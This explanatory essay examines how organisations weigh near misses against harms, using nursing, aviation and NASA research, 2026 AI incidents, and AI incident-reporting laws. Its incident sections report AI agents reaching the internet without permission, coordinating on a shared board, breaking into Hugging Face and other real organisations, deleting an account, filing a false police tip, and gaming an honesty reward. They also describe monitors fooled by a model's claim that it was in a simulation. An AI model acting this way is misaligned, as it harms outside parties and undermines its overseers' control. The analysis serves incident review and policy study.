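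Some near misses go unreported because a report would expose something worse. For *Understanding nurses' experiences with near-miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals*, Lee (2021) interviewed nine South Korean nurses. One had forgotten to take a patient's blood pressure and recorded a plausible number instead. The next day the patient's blood pressure was far too high, and the nurse claimed to have seen nothing abnormal the day before. The nurse asked Lee whether this was a near miss. Reporting it would have required admitting to inventing a medical record. An engineer who had quietly switched off a check to meet a deadline would be in the same position if the only thing that prevented harm was that the server happened to be down that night.

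### What pilots learned from their own close calls

Staff who write up a close call may still learn nothing from it. *Choosing remedies after accidents* (Morris, Moore and Sim, 1999) describes research on pilots who had come close to an accident. The pilots often thought about how things could have gone worse and how they could have gone better, but only the second helped them learn.

One part of the research analysed narrative reports that experienced pilots had filed in a NASA database after real dangerous incidents. Pilots were more likely to draw lessons when they imagined how they could have reduced the danger by acting differently (self-focused upward counterfactuals). The other part put students in a flight simulator and randomly assigned them to different accountability conditions. Those accountable to organisational superiors had fewer of these self-critical thoughts and learned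 less from the danger.

This complicates the idea that vivid near misses get too much weight. A narrow escape may be memorable because it prompts downward counterfactuals, but judging by the pilots, these do little to change what people do next time. Reviewers of the failed deletion could spend an hour discussing what the company would have told the customer and produce no remedy.

The pilots' reports are weaker evidence than the simulator experiments. A pilot who writes "I should have asked the tower to repeat the instruction" has nearly stated the lesson already, so self-critical thoughts and lessons would appear together even if neither caused the other. In the simulator experiments, the researchers assigned accountability at random, which avoids this problem when measuring its effect on learning, but they did not randomize self-critical thoughts. It is therefore less certain that accountability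 reduced learning by suppressing those thoughts.

What people have to account for may matter as much as whom they answer to. In *Accountability and Close-Call Counterfactuals*, Markman and Tetlock compared people who felt accountable only for their results with people who had to explain how they made their decisions. The second group distinguished more sharply between a clear win and a win they had nearly lost, and between a clear loss and a loss they had nearly avoided. So a review that asks engineers why they gave the agent its permissions could give a near miss more weight than a review that asks what the company lost. It is unclear whether that would correct a tendency to dismiss near misses or lead reviewers to overreact, because the experiment measured people's reactions and not whether those reactions suited the risk.

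The two results are compatible. Having to explain a decision may make people notice how narrowly it succeeded, while answering to a boss who decides on promotions may stop them from admitting it. Many software companies try to separate these two pressures with blameless reviews, which look for causes without assigning fault. Such a review ought to make self-criticism safer, but if participants think it means nobody should mention individual decisions, it could suppress the kind of thoughts the pilots learned from.

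### Remedies aimed at people

"If only" thinking can lead reviewers to settle on one person's mistake and then try to correct that person. Morris, Moore and Sim tested this with a story about a lawn-mower factory. A new model arrives at irregular intervals, so workers start "reaching up the line" to begin work early. This nearly causes accidents, and the foreman tells them to stop. Then a worker called Paul loses his balance while reaching and knocks a mower onto expensive instruments.

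When 54 students considered two possible remedies carefully, they rated the likely effectiveness of changing the work environment at 5.51 out of 7, against 3.31 for changing the workers. Only 13 per cent rated changing the workers higher. The story is designed to favour changing the environment, since the uneven line will tempt anyone who works on it.

In the next experiment, 58 management students first completed a sentence that began "If only" and ended with the accident not happening. Nearly half wrote about Paul. Of those, 56 per cent then proposed a remedy aimed at workers, such as retraining, compared with 13 per cent of the students who had written about the assembly line. Among 93 museum visitors, the corresponding figures were 49 and 21 per cent.

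That could mean that people who blame workers do so in both answers. The researchers therefore told 62 other students what to write about. After writing a sentence about the worker, 24 per cent preferred the worker-focused remedy, compared with 12 per cent after writing no sentence and 9 per cent after writing one about the line. When people wrote about a remedy first, it did not affect which "if only" thought they preferred. The thought therefore seems to influence the choice of remedy, rather than the reverse.

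The effect is real but its size is uncertain. Each group had only about 20 students. The group that wrote about the worker differed significantly from the group that wrote about the line, but neither differed significantly from the group that wrote no sentence. So the experiment shows that the first detail people choose to change in "if only" thinking can affect the remedy they propose, but not that such thinking makes remedies worse in general.

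After the failed deletion, one reviewer might think "if only the engineer had written a clearer instruction" and order a training session. Another might think "if only the agent had understood the instruction" and ask for changes to the model. Morris and colleagues cite evidence that people find it easier to imagine changing human actions than changing other causes. We don't know whether people treat an AI agent's actions the same way, but it seems likely enough to worry about. Either remedy could leave the broken check and the permission to delete databases in place.

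This seems to contradict the pilot research, in which thinking about one's own actions helped, but I think the results differ because pilots and managers can change different things. Pilots can't redesign the airport between flights, so the useful lesson for them is about their own conduct, whereas a lesson about Paul distracts a manager who could redesign the assembly line. An AI developer's review needs both kinds of lesson. Engineers should be free to say what they would do differently, and managers should still have to ask why one unclear instruction was enough to endanger a customer's data.

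Comparing an event with earlier ones may also help. Morris and colleagues contrast searching for a single root cause with comparing the event with other accidents and non-accidents. Investigators of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant first reached a diagnosis by closely reconstructing the event, then revised it when they considered the plant's history of related incidents. But such comparisons need a record of earlier incidents, including the ones that staff fixed and forgot.

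### The near misses airlines learned from

Airlines keep unusually good records of near misses, but they still learned from them selectively. Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley examined safety data on 64 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016), a release from Brigham Young University, the airlines improved their safety after their own and other airlines' accidents. They improved after near misses only when there were obvious signs of risk.

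According to Georgetown University, airlines learned from a near miss only if it fell into a recognised category and people knew that the category had caused accidents before. Fires on board and ice on the wings met both conditions. Airlines treated other events as benign, including software faults in cockpit displays, poor handling of an aircraft as it slowed down after landing, congestion on taxiways, false alarms and the incapacitation of a crew member.

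An airline can't investigate everything. Madsen says that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68 per cent of commercial flights, and very few of these errors lead to an accident. Past accidents are a sensible guide to which errors matter. If taxiway congestion is much less dangerous than a fire, airlines are right to respond less to it, and the lack of improvement afterwards doesn't prove that they under-weighted it. Proving that would require knowing how much risk each category carried. The press releases don't give figures for this, or for how much safety improved after each kind of event.

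The airlines' rule can't identify a danger until it has killed somebody. Madsen and his colleagues want the industry to look for unrecognised risks before an accident reveals them. That matters more in a young industry. Commercial aviation has learned from decades of accidents that ice is dangerous, but AI agents have been doing consequential work for only a few years and have had few failures that caused serious harm. A developer that followed the airlines' rule would dismiss most of its near misses for lack of a precedent.

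People do not always recognise a close call. An aircraft that nearly fails to stop on the runway may have come closer to disaster than one with a small, quickly extinguished fire. If the airline learns only from the fire, the familiarity of the danger has influenced it more than how close each aircraft came to disaster. The closeness effect predicts a different error, and this one seems to have mattered more in the airline data.

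### What leaders say is important

NASA staff recognised more near misses when their leaders made safety a priority. *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*, with Dillon as lead author, used a database of anomaly reports from unmanned missions. Staff reported near misses at higher rates when the organisation had a stronger safety climate and when the project had higher stakes. Each factor had its own effect, and the two also interacted.

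*What Your Company Can Learn from NASA's Tragedies* (2014), an article on the engineering website Design World, says that the study's data covered 1989 to 2010 and that *Columbia* launched when NASA's staff were reporting few near misses. Madsen, who also worked on the study, believes that "we tend to over-weigh what happened instead of what could have happened". He thinks effective leadership can change this if managers back up what they say, because employees quickly notice what their managers really value.

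Later laboratory experiments confirmed that emphasizing safety and emphasizing the project's importance each made people more likely to tell a near miss from a success. High-stakes missions may simply produce more anomalies or have more engineers watching, but the researchers gave participants the event to judge, so a difference in the number of events can't explain the experimental result.

Paying more attention to important projects could both help and hinder an AI developer. It is reasonable to look harder at a system that could do more damage, but importance inside a company often means money or prestige. Staff might scrutinise every odd result from a new flagship model and overlook the same behaviour in a small internal tool with access to the customer database. The log would then reflect where people expected trouble as well as where it nearly occurred.

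None of this research establishes when a company's emphasis on safety becomes excessive. The NASA study measured whether people recognised near misses, and more recognition was an improvement because people had been counting them as successes. If a company's leaders talked about nothing but safety, staff could presumably end up reporting too much and fixing things that hardly mattered.

### How software engineers handle failures

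Nurses and pilots work under conditions unlike those at an AI company. The closest evidence comes from software engineering. *Learning From Software Failures* (Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with ten engineers in the flight-software department of a national space research centre. It also draws on five interviews at other organisations where failures can have serious consequences, in defence, health care, manufacturing and the car industry. Its definition of a failure includes defects that engineers catch before any damage occurs, so it covers some near misses as well as harm events.

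They expected such organisations to be good at learning from failures, but all ten engineers said that they had no formal process for reflecting on one. A member of the department said that "we study the problem in order to fix the problem", without trying to learn from it. Hewitt and Chreim heard something very similar in the Canadian hospital. Everyone also said they kept meeting the same kinds of failure, sometimes because the person who had fixed the problem last time had left or had forgotten.

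One senior engineer held much of the department's knowledge of past work. The other engineers all named this person as the one to ask when something went wrong. The senior engineer had a questionnaire for reflecting on failures, which asked whether each could happen again, but nobody else mentioned it. When the interviewer pointed this out, the senior engineer admitted that people did not use it. A company can therefore have a review form, and even describe it in a published policy, but the form may have little influence on the work.

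One engineer said that the team studied issues according to their criticality, which the researchers took to mean their potential for damage. By that rule, an attempted deletion would deserve a review even if the database survived. Another engineer said that bigger issues got their own entry in the tracking system, while something that came up in a local discussion probably went unrecorded. Whether a failed command is recorded would then depend on whether the first person to see it considers it a big issue.

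The study is small, and two of the ten interviewees were also co-authors, though they did not help collect or analyse the data. It also did not directly compare near misses with harm events. But people have more reason to flatter the organisation they work for than to exaggerate its failings, so the unflattering result is fairly credible.

### What it takes for a close call to reach a review

The agent's failed deletion command on the night the server was down can affect what the company does only if an engineer recognises it as a near miss and can report it safely and reasonably easily. The form or the reviewers also need a category that fits it, ideally one that doesn't depend on a previous disaster. The people who set up the agent have to be able to name their own part in what happened, or reviewers may never examine the decision that made the deletion possible.

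A completed deletion depends much less on staff choosing to report it. The customer notices that the data is gone and complains, and after that nobody at the company can treat the event as a success or keep it in a private chat. Harm events are therefore more likely than near misses to reach reviewers. Even a company with perfectly unbiased reviewers would probably give near misses too little weight overall, because it would never see most of them.

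The same process can give some near misses too much weight compared with others. Suppose a dramatic close call has a 90 per cent chance of getting past each of the four obstacles, and a dull one that provides equally good evidence has a 50 per cent chance. If the obstacles are independent, about 66 per cent of the dramatic ones will lead to a useful review (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), but only about 6 per cent of the dull ones. These percentages are invented to show how a moderate preference at each step can become a tenfold difference by the end. In this example, reviewers who gave every case the same care would still spend nearly all their time on dramatic close calls.

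An audit of the company's reviews would miss this imbalance because the reviews would not include the dull events. Hewitt and Chreim mention a recommendation that hospitals check randomly chosen patient charts for unreported harmless incidents. AI developers could do this more easily than hospitals if they keep complete records of their agents' commands. Someone could randomly sample a few hundred commands that failed or were blocked by a check, decide which were near misses, and count how many of those appear in the incident log.

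## How AI developers treated warnings before and after harm in 2026

Two AI developers published enough about their own failures in 2026 to show how staff reacted to warnings before and after someone outside the company was harmed. OpenAI described the weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its records for similar events and published what it found.

Nearly all of these events happened while the companies were training models or running evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. In a cybersecurity evaluation, an agent tries to break into practice systems. It is supposed to stay within a closed environment and not access anyone else's computers.

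### OpenAI's warnings before the breach

On 8 May, an agent that OpenAI was training received a task that required files from the internet, but the agent had no internet access. It tried to get access and failed. This was a near miss, but the earliest sighting by staff mentioned in OpenAI's technical report came more than two weeks later. After that, staff had four occasions to act.

| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
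|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board that agents shared, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to agents in an evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
| 5 July | An outage, and signs of an intruder with administrator-level control of an internal service | Responders took the service offline and rebuilt it, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
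| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity on internal systems | Responders began stopping the evaluation the same day |

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July without OpenAI's knowledge. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). It traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July.

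This sequence fits outcome bias better than the closeness effect. In May and June, staff saw agents going beyond their limits but saw no damage, and the work went on. The outage disrupted OpenAI's own research, and staff responded quickly. Even then, responders treated it mainly as a security fault. They closed the routes they knew about, but agents regained internet access early on 8 July. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered, although one team had seen the board in May and responders had come across it in June.

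OpenAI does not give the on-call staff's reasons for the decision of 27 June, so any explanation is a guess. They had traced the alert to a cybersecurity evaluation, which ought to produce activity that looks like hacking, so the evaluation may have seemed to explain the alert. An alert with no known source might have worried them more.

Responders began stopping the evaluation on 19 July, a day before OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, so they did not need proof of outside harm to act. But by then the agents had got much further into OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face had also announced three days earlier that an AI agent had attacked it, which could have made staff more suspicious.

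### What OpenAI did once it knew

The response after the breach was much larger. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company isolated the model behind most of the attack, paused a form of training on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. The paper calls the breach a "warning shot", which treats a harmful event as a near miss for something worse. Forlini does the same by imagining a similar attack on a bank or hospital.

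People who had that picture in mind might well have reacted more strongly. But the breach also gave OpenAI new evidence, since agents had now attacked a real company without any human telling them to. Either could explain the pause in training. Outside pressure was a third influence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states asked it to preserve documents. Nobody outside would have subpoenaed OpenAI over the alert of 27 June. The difference between the two responses therefore exaggerates how far OpenAI changed its estimate of the risk.

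OpenAI then adopted new rules for escalation, meaning who must hear about an event and what they must do:

- The company is developing severity levels for behaviour that may show a model acting against its developers' intentions, with a set response at each level. The triggers include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents.
- The rules will specify which teams must take part, who can pause or end the activity, and who can approve a restart.
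- Automated monitors now page researchers and security engineers when a model does something that the monitors class as dangerous or misaligned.
- For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

These rules address the problem of forms that grade an event only by its damage. A failed attempt can now trigger a response, so the 8 May event could have counted. The 30-minute rule would also have changed the 27 June decision if OpenAI had placed that alert in the most severe class. The responders had found real activity, not a false positive, and judged that it could continue.

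The rule might also have made a difference on 19 July, when the alert came at 12:03 and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from its internal systems at 14:43. A pause at 12:33 could have prevented that.

A rule that makes people pause when in doubt will also stop a lot of harmless work, and a busy team can avoid the pause by dismissing alerts as false positives too quickly. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from that breach, so they should do well on that case and may do worse on an incident that looks different. Their value also depends on how often they raise false alarms.

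### What Anthropic found in its own records

Anthropic began reviewing its past evaluations because of OpenAI's disclosure. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company says it started reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, when it found transcripts (full records of a model's reasoning and actions) in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had accessed real organisations' systems.

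A set-up mistake gave the evaluations internet access that Anthropic and its outside partner thought they lacked. Neither had noticed, nor had two of the three organisations, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. These were harm events, and in one the model downloaded user records and deleted an account. A customer with a deleted database would complain, but nobody did here, so the harm was as easy to overlook as a near miss.

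Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, that the search missed. Staff came across it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

This suggests that a harm event at one developer can make another search its own records, much as American airlines improved after other airlines' accidents. It doesn't show reviewers playing down a near miss, because no reviewer had looked. Stopping every cybersecurity evaluation on 23 July was a strong response to what still looked like a possible near miss, but staff already knew from OpenAI's announcement how badly such an event could end.

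Both companies had watched their evaluations less closely than some of their other work. OpenAI's monitors read its models' reasoning in many training runs, but not in the evaluations behind the breach. Anthropic says its own monitoring effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. As a possible reason, it suggests that a practice range with fictional targets may seem low-risk because nothing in it is real. A belief like that is hard to correct because staff who think an activity is safe don't look for the near misses that might change their minds.

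### Warnings that reviewers dismissed

The best published evidence about routine triage at an AI developer concerns training environments, the tasks on which a model practises and earns rewards. An environment that lets a model earn rewards by cheating is a hazard, because the model may learn to cheat. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's automated monitors flagged some flawed environments, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

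Workload probably contributed to the dismissals. Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could check them, and a person had to judge each one that the monitors flagged. A reviewer with a long queue can clear it fastest by dismissing flags. That would lead to under-weighting even among reviewers with no outcome bias or false sense of safety. Anthropic does not say how many valid flags its reviewers dismissed, or whether they were better at judging flags linked to actual harm.

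To test how much such flaws can matter, Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its closed environment and attack other systems. The same model without this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. Dismissing a valid flag can therefore cause harm. But training only on known bad environments is an extreme case, and the experiment doesn't show how much damage a few of them do among many good ones.

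### Strong responses when little harm had occurred

Anthropic reacted strongly to some other warnings. In February, staff saw signs that a model in training was cheating. The model wrote notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that did not mention one, and added many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version of the model. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments, and brought those back only after staff had fixed the problems. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

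As far as Anthropic knew, no outside harm had prompted its response in February. The January break-in had already happened, but nobody would find it for months. AI developers therefore don't always ignore warnings until something goes wrong. The February case doesn't support the closeness effect either, because odd notes in code comments would hardly have felt like a narrow escape from disaster. Staff seem to have acted because they understood what the notes meant, and because going back three days was a fairly easy remedy early in the problem.

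The strongest candidate for over-weighting came in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around data restrictions, and doing other things it should not have done. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and rates them much less severe than the summer's incidents. Yet it cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

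One of these actions was a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates it to 18 July, when Anthropic had told a small Claude model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police took the tip seriously, pointing out that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families". They also said that Anthropic had not told them for months, according to Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026). Anthropic was comparing the tip with break-ins at other companies, whereas a detective would be more likely to think about the hours a believable false tip could waste, or the family it could mislead. Both could be right about what happened and still disagree about how severe it was.

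Cutting off internet access looks more reasonable when we consider the hazard, though it looks excessive if we consider only the effects of these actions. Models with internet access had already broken into real organisations during Anthropic's tests, and a few more cases, even mild ones, were evidence that the problem extended beyond cybersecurity exercises. The suspension also makes realistic testing harder, because models can't reach live websites. Anthropic would have to compare that drawback with a written estimate of future harm before anyone could say the response over-weighted these cases.

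The timing also makes October a poor test of the closeness effect. By then Anthropic had spent more than two months dealing with harm events, so its staff might have reacted strongly to any new case. The February and April warnings are better evidence because they came before Anthropic knew of any harm, but they concerned hazards and bad habits in training, not outcomes that nearly happened.

### The alerts that staff dismissed correctly

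Like the accounts of the shuttle losses, OpenAI's report describes the warnings that came before harm but leaves out any similar warnings that weren't followed by harm.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that OpenAI's responders received 300 alerts like the one on 27 June in a year, let the work continue each time, and were wrong once. Someone who read only the review of the breach would see the one wrong decision and none of the 299 right ones, so hindsight can make ordinary judgement look like neglect.

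Staff can be right about nearly every alert and still give alerts too little weight, because they have to consider the size of the possible harm as well as its probability. If each pause cost $1,000 and the one mistake cost $10 million, pausing for all 300 alerts would have cost only $300,000.

Anthropic's second search is a rare example that shows how many false leads there can be. After finding the January incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to examine the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. It found the four incidents it already knew about, which involved seven runs, and no others as severe. That is about one serious run for every 1.3 million flagged transcripts. The scan was deliberately broad, and a web address in a transcript is a much weaker sign than a security alert, so the ratio doesn't apply to OpenAI's responders.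 Still, people reviewing flags like these would have good reason to expect the next one to be a false lead.

OpenAI's wording leaves some doubt about how far it blames its staff. The technical report says that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the summary published the same day says they "should have". Only "should" implies a mistake, since "could" also fits a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

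The best way to limit hindsight is to consider only what people knew at the time. On 27 June, the responders had traced the alert to agents that were using an improvised message board and moving through the network from an internal service. They could recognise from this that agents were operating outside the evaluation's intended limits, without foreseeing the Hugging Face incident. Their decision is probably the clearest example of under-weighting in these reviews, though the case would be stronger if OpenAI published the other alerts that its staff handled that month.

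### What the companies chose to publish

Selection also affects the published accounts. In its first announcement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the breach "unprecedented", presented its findings as preliminary, and did not mention the warnings of May and June. Forlini reports that OpenAI staff told the Black Hat security conference on 5 August that the activity leading up to the breach had begun in May. The fuller account, describing how staff responded to the earlier warnings, came three weeks later.

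According to Forlini, OpenAI asked two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, by which time the May sighting, the June alert and the outage were over. The groups could study how the agents behaved during the attack, but the public account of how staff treated the earlier warnings comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Axios also covered those warnings, but drew on OpenAI's report.

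Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so METR could in principle examine weeks in which nothing went wrong. It also allows employees to share confidential information.

A company also has reasons to publicise its own caution. Anthropic described the February rollback at the end of August, a month after it disclosed three break-ins. The rollback could be typical of how Anthropic treats warnings, or it could be the best example available. Anthropic had less to gain from admitting that reviewers had dismissed valid flags, which makes that admission more credible.

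Published reviews also contain little about near misses. In August, Anthropic reviewed recent evaluations and found that models had exploited several faults in its closed environments without compromising any outside system. It gave these cases two sentences and said it was working on the faults, while the break-ins got two long reports. But the length of a public report is a poor measure of the attention an event received inside the company. Readers want to know more about break-ins, and staff may still have spent weeks on the faults.

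### Records that don't depend on a reporter

Software can record an agent's actions whether or not anyone thinks they matter. This let Anthropic find three incidents within about a day of starting to look, although the earliest was three months old. A hospital could not review all its past injections this way, because a near miss there usually leaves no record unless somebody writes one.

Automatic records don't depend on someone deciding to report, but people still have to read them and judge what they mean. The transcript of the January incident existed for about seven months before anyone recognised its importance. On 27 June, the monitoring tool worked, but people decided to let the evaluation continue. Anthropic's monitors likewise flagged the flawed environments, and people dismissed the flags. At these companies, near misses seem to be discounted mainly when people judge them, whereas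 the hospital research found that many were never reported.

AI helps reviewers get through the volume of records but introduces its own errors. Anthropic tested new monitors on the transcripts of its earlier incidents, and some, which relied on the model's written reasoning, missed the most worrying case. The model had repeatedly written that everything around it was a simulation. The monitors accepted this reassuring explanation, as a human reader also might, and concluded that no real harm was occurring.

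### Rerunning a close call

A developer can also return a model to an earlier point in a transcript and run it again. In the third of Anthropic's July incidents, an internal research model broke into a real company's systems, later recognised that the company was real, and stopped. Anthropic was at first cautiously optimistic about this, noting in its July report that only the newest of the three models had stopped. It also described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models themselves.

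On this reading, the outcome was a sign of resilience, but the reruns undermined that view. When Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it had stopped and let it take up to ten more actions, the model stopped within that limit in only 5.5 per cent of the reruns, so the original outcome may have been mostly luck.

The single stop was very weak evidence. Adding one success to the cautious Beta(1,1) prior gives an estimated two-in-three chance that the model will stop next time, but the reruns put its chance of stopping within ten actions at about one in eighteen. A reviewer who had only the original transcript could not have discovered that.

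Despite the low figure, the model might eventually have stopped, since Anthropic points out that it might have had many chances to do so. If each stretch of ten actions offered an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, the model would have been about as likely as not to stop within 120 actions. But the stretches may not be independent, because a model that has continued despite the evidence once may keep doing so. Anthropic says it doesn't know which possibility is closer to the truth.

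Evidence that the situation was real affected whether the model stopped, but the model always stopped only when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real. It never stopped when Anthropic replaced the real company's name with a fictional one or made other identifying details look fake.

Reruns can also test the "if only" thoughts that lead reviewers to choose a remedy. In the incident with the deleted account, a reviewer might think "if only the model had known that this was a real company". But when Anthropic added a record showing that the business was several years old, the model still acted against the company in about 67 per cent of reruns, compared with 69 per cent without it. Another reviewer might think "if only the model had known that it had no permission", which leads to a much better remedy. A notice on the company's system forbidding access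 reduced the figure to about 23 per cent, and an explicit instruction to the model reduced it to zero.

The timing of a remedy also matters. In reruns of the most worrying incident, reminding the model which systems were off limits made it stop 90 per cent of the time when the reminder came immediately before the next action, but only 40 per cent of the time when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder. An engineer who tested only the first timing would have thought the problem nearly solved.

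These figures have limits. A rerun starts with the model's earlier actions in place, which may make it more likely to continue. Anthropic also used another AI model to simulate the systems' replies in longer reruns, and relied heavily on AI to classify the results. It trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage, so the 5.5 per cent figure is less certain than the finding that evidence of a real target made the model more likely to stop.

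Anthropic can rerun a model to measure how often it stops, but OpenAI can't return its responders to 27 June and count how often they would let the evaluation continue. Testing their judgement would require showing them written cases or a log with the outcomes hidden.

Reruns could still correct people's tendency to give some near misses too much weight and others too little. If an escape frightened everyone but reruns of the same situation almost never end in harm, the company can reduce its response. An event with a dull log entry deserves far more attention than it got if one rerun in three ends badly. To find such events, a developer would have to rerun a random sample of ordinary transcripts in a closed copy of the system, as well as the few that had already alarmed somebody.

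## What reporting laws and public databases do with near misses

A law can affect how much weight a near miss gets before any reviewer looks at it. If an event is legally reportable, somebody has to establish the facts by a deadline, and lawyers and senior managers will probably take an interest. If it isn't, its weight depends on the engineers who noticed it. The new laws on AI incidents mostly don't require developers to report near misses.

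### Where the laws draw the line

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", which it defines by the harm done. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A company has two days to report an infrastructure disruption, ten to report a death and fifteen to report anything else.

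The Act applies to "high-risk" AI systems and to general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026). The deadlines come from the rules for high-risk systems. An amendment in July postponed the duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so the deadlines may have little effect before then.

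California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, already applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models. They must report a "critical safety incident", of which there are four kinds:

- Someone gains access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm.
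- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

Only the deception clause can cover an event that hurt nobody. Its threshold is also high, since the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury.

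New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the legislature's bill with almost the exact text of California's SB 53, and that legislators then negotiated some stronger measures back in. The rewrite may have excluded some near misses. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* reported that incidents under the earlier bill could include "alarming behavior from the models themselves", although Sidhu and colleagues note that the bill tied incidents to very large harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries.

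Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* explains that this period begins when the developer determines that an incident occurred, so a company that takes a month to decide whether an event qualifies may still meet the deadline.

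### A dangerous command stopped in time

Suppose a developer runs an agent for an electricity company, and the agent issues a command that would cut off power to a hospital. An operator cancels it with seconds to spare. If all three laws cover the developer and the agent, they have these results:

| What happened | EU AI Act | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator cancels the command | No report | No report | No report |
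| The agent lies to the developer's monitor to get the command through, but the operator cancels it | No report | Report within 15 days if the lie shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Report within 72 hours on the same condition |
| The power goes off and a patient dies | Report within 10 days | Report within 15 days if the developer had lost control of the agent | Report within 72 hours on the same condition |

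None of the laws bases a developer's duty on how close the event came to harm, so the closeness effect is not built into the rules. The duty is the same whether the operator cancelled the command with one second left or with an hour left. It does depend heavily on the outcome, which is reasonable if reports are meant to bring help after a disaster, but much less so if they are meant to help people learn what might cause the next one.

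The deception clause is better for learning because it depends on what the model did rather than how the event ended. A model that lies to its monitor may well lie again, whether or not an operator caught it this time. But a lie that endangers one hospital might not show a risk of 50 deaths. The security alert of 27 June, after which OpenAI's staff let an evaluation continue, also involved no injury, so only this clause could have made it reportable under California's definition.

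Under the California and New York thresholds, the company would not have to report the agent that nearly deleted a customer's database, even if the agent had succeeded. Both laws therefore treat the near miss and the harm event alike in this case. In the EU, the completed deletion might count as serious harm to property.

Even when a developer must report an incident, the report contains little that would help anyone weigh a near miss. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) lists four items for the report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer does not have to explain what prevented the harm or estimate how likely that harm was.

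Near misses could also reach the authorities through developers' risk assessments. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A careful assessor would probably draw on near misses, but the developer decides whether to include them. The public will see very little of this. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests and will publish only an anonymised annual summary, the first due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

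### Whether companies should have to report near misses

Lawmakers could make the duty to report begin at an earlier stage. Wei and Heim divide the path to harm into four stages: hazard, situation, near miss and harm event. A hazard becomes a situation when the system enters an environment where the harm could happen. For example, an agent that misreads instructions is a hazard while it runs on test data and becomes a situation when the company gives it access to customers' files.

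Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, dams and health care. Mandatory reporting generally covers severe harm, while near-miss systems tend to be voluntary. The researchers whose work they reviewed agree that people who report their own near misses shouldn't be punished, since they caused no harm.

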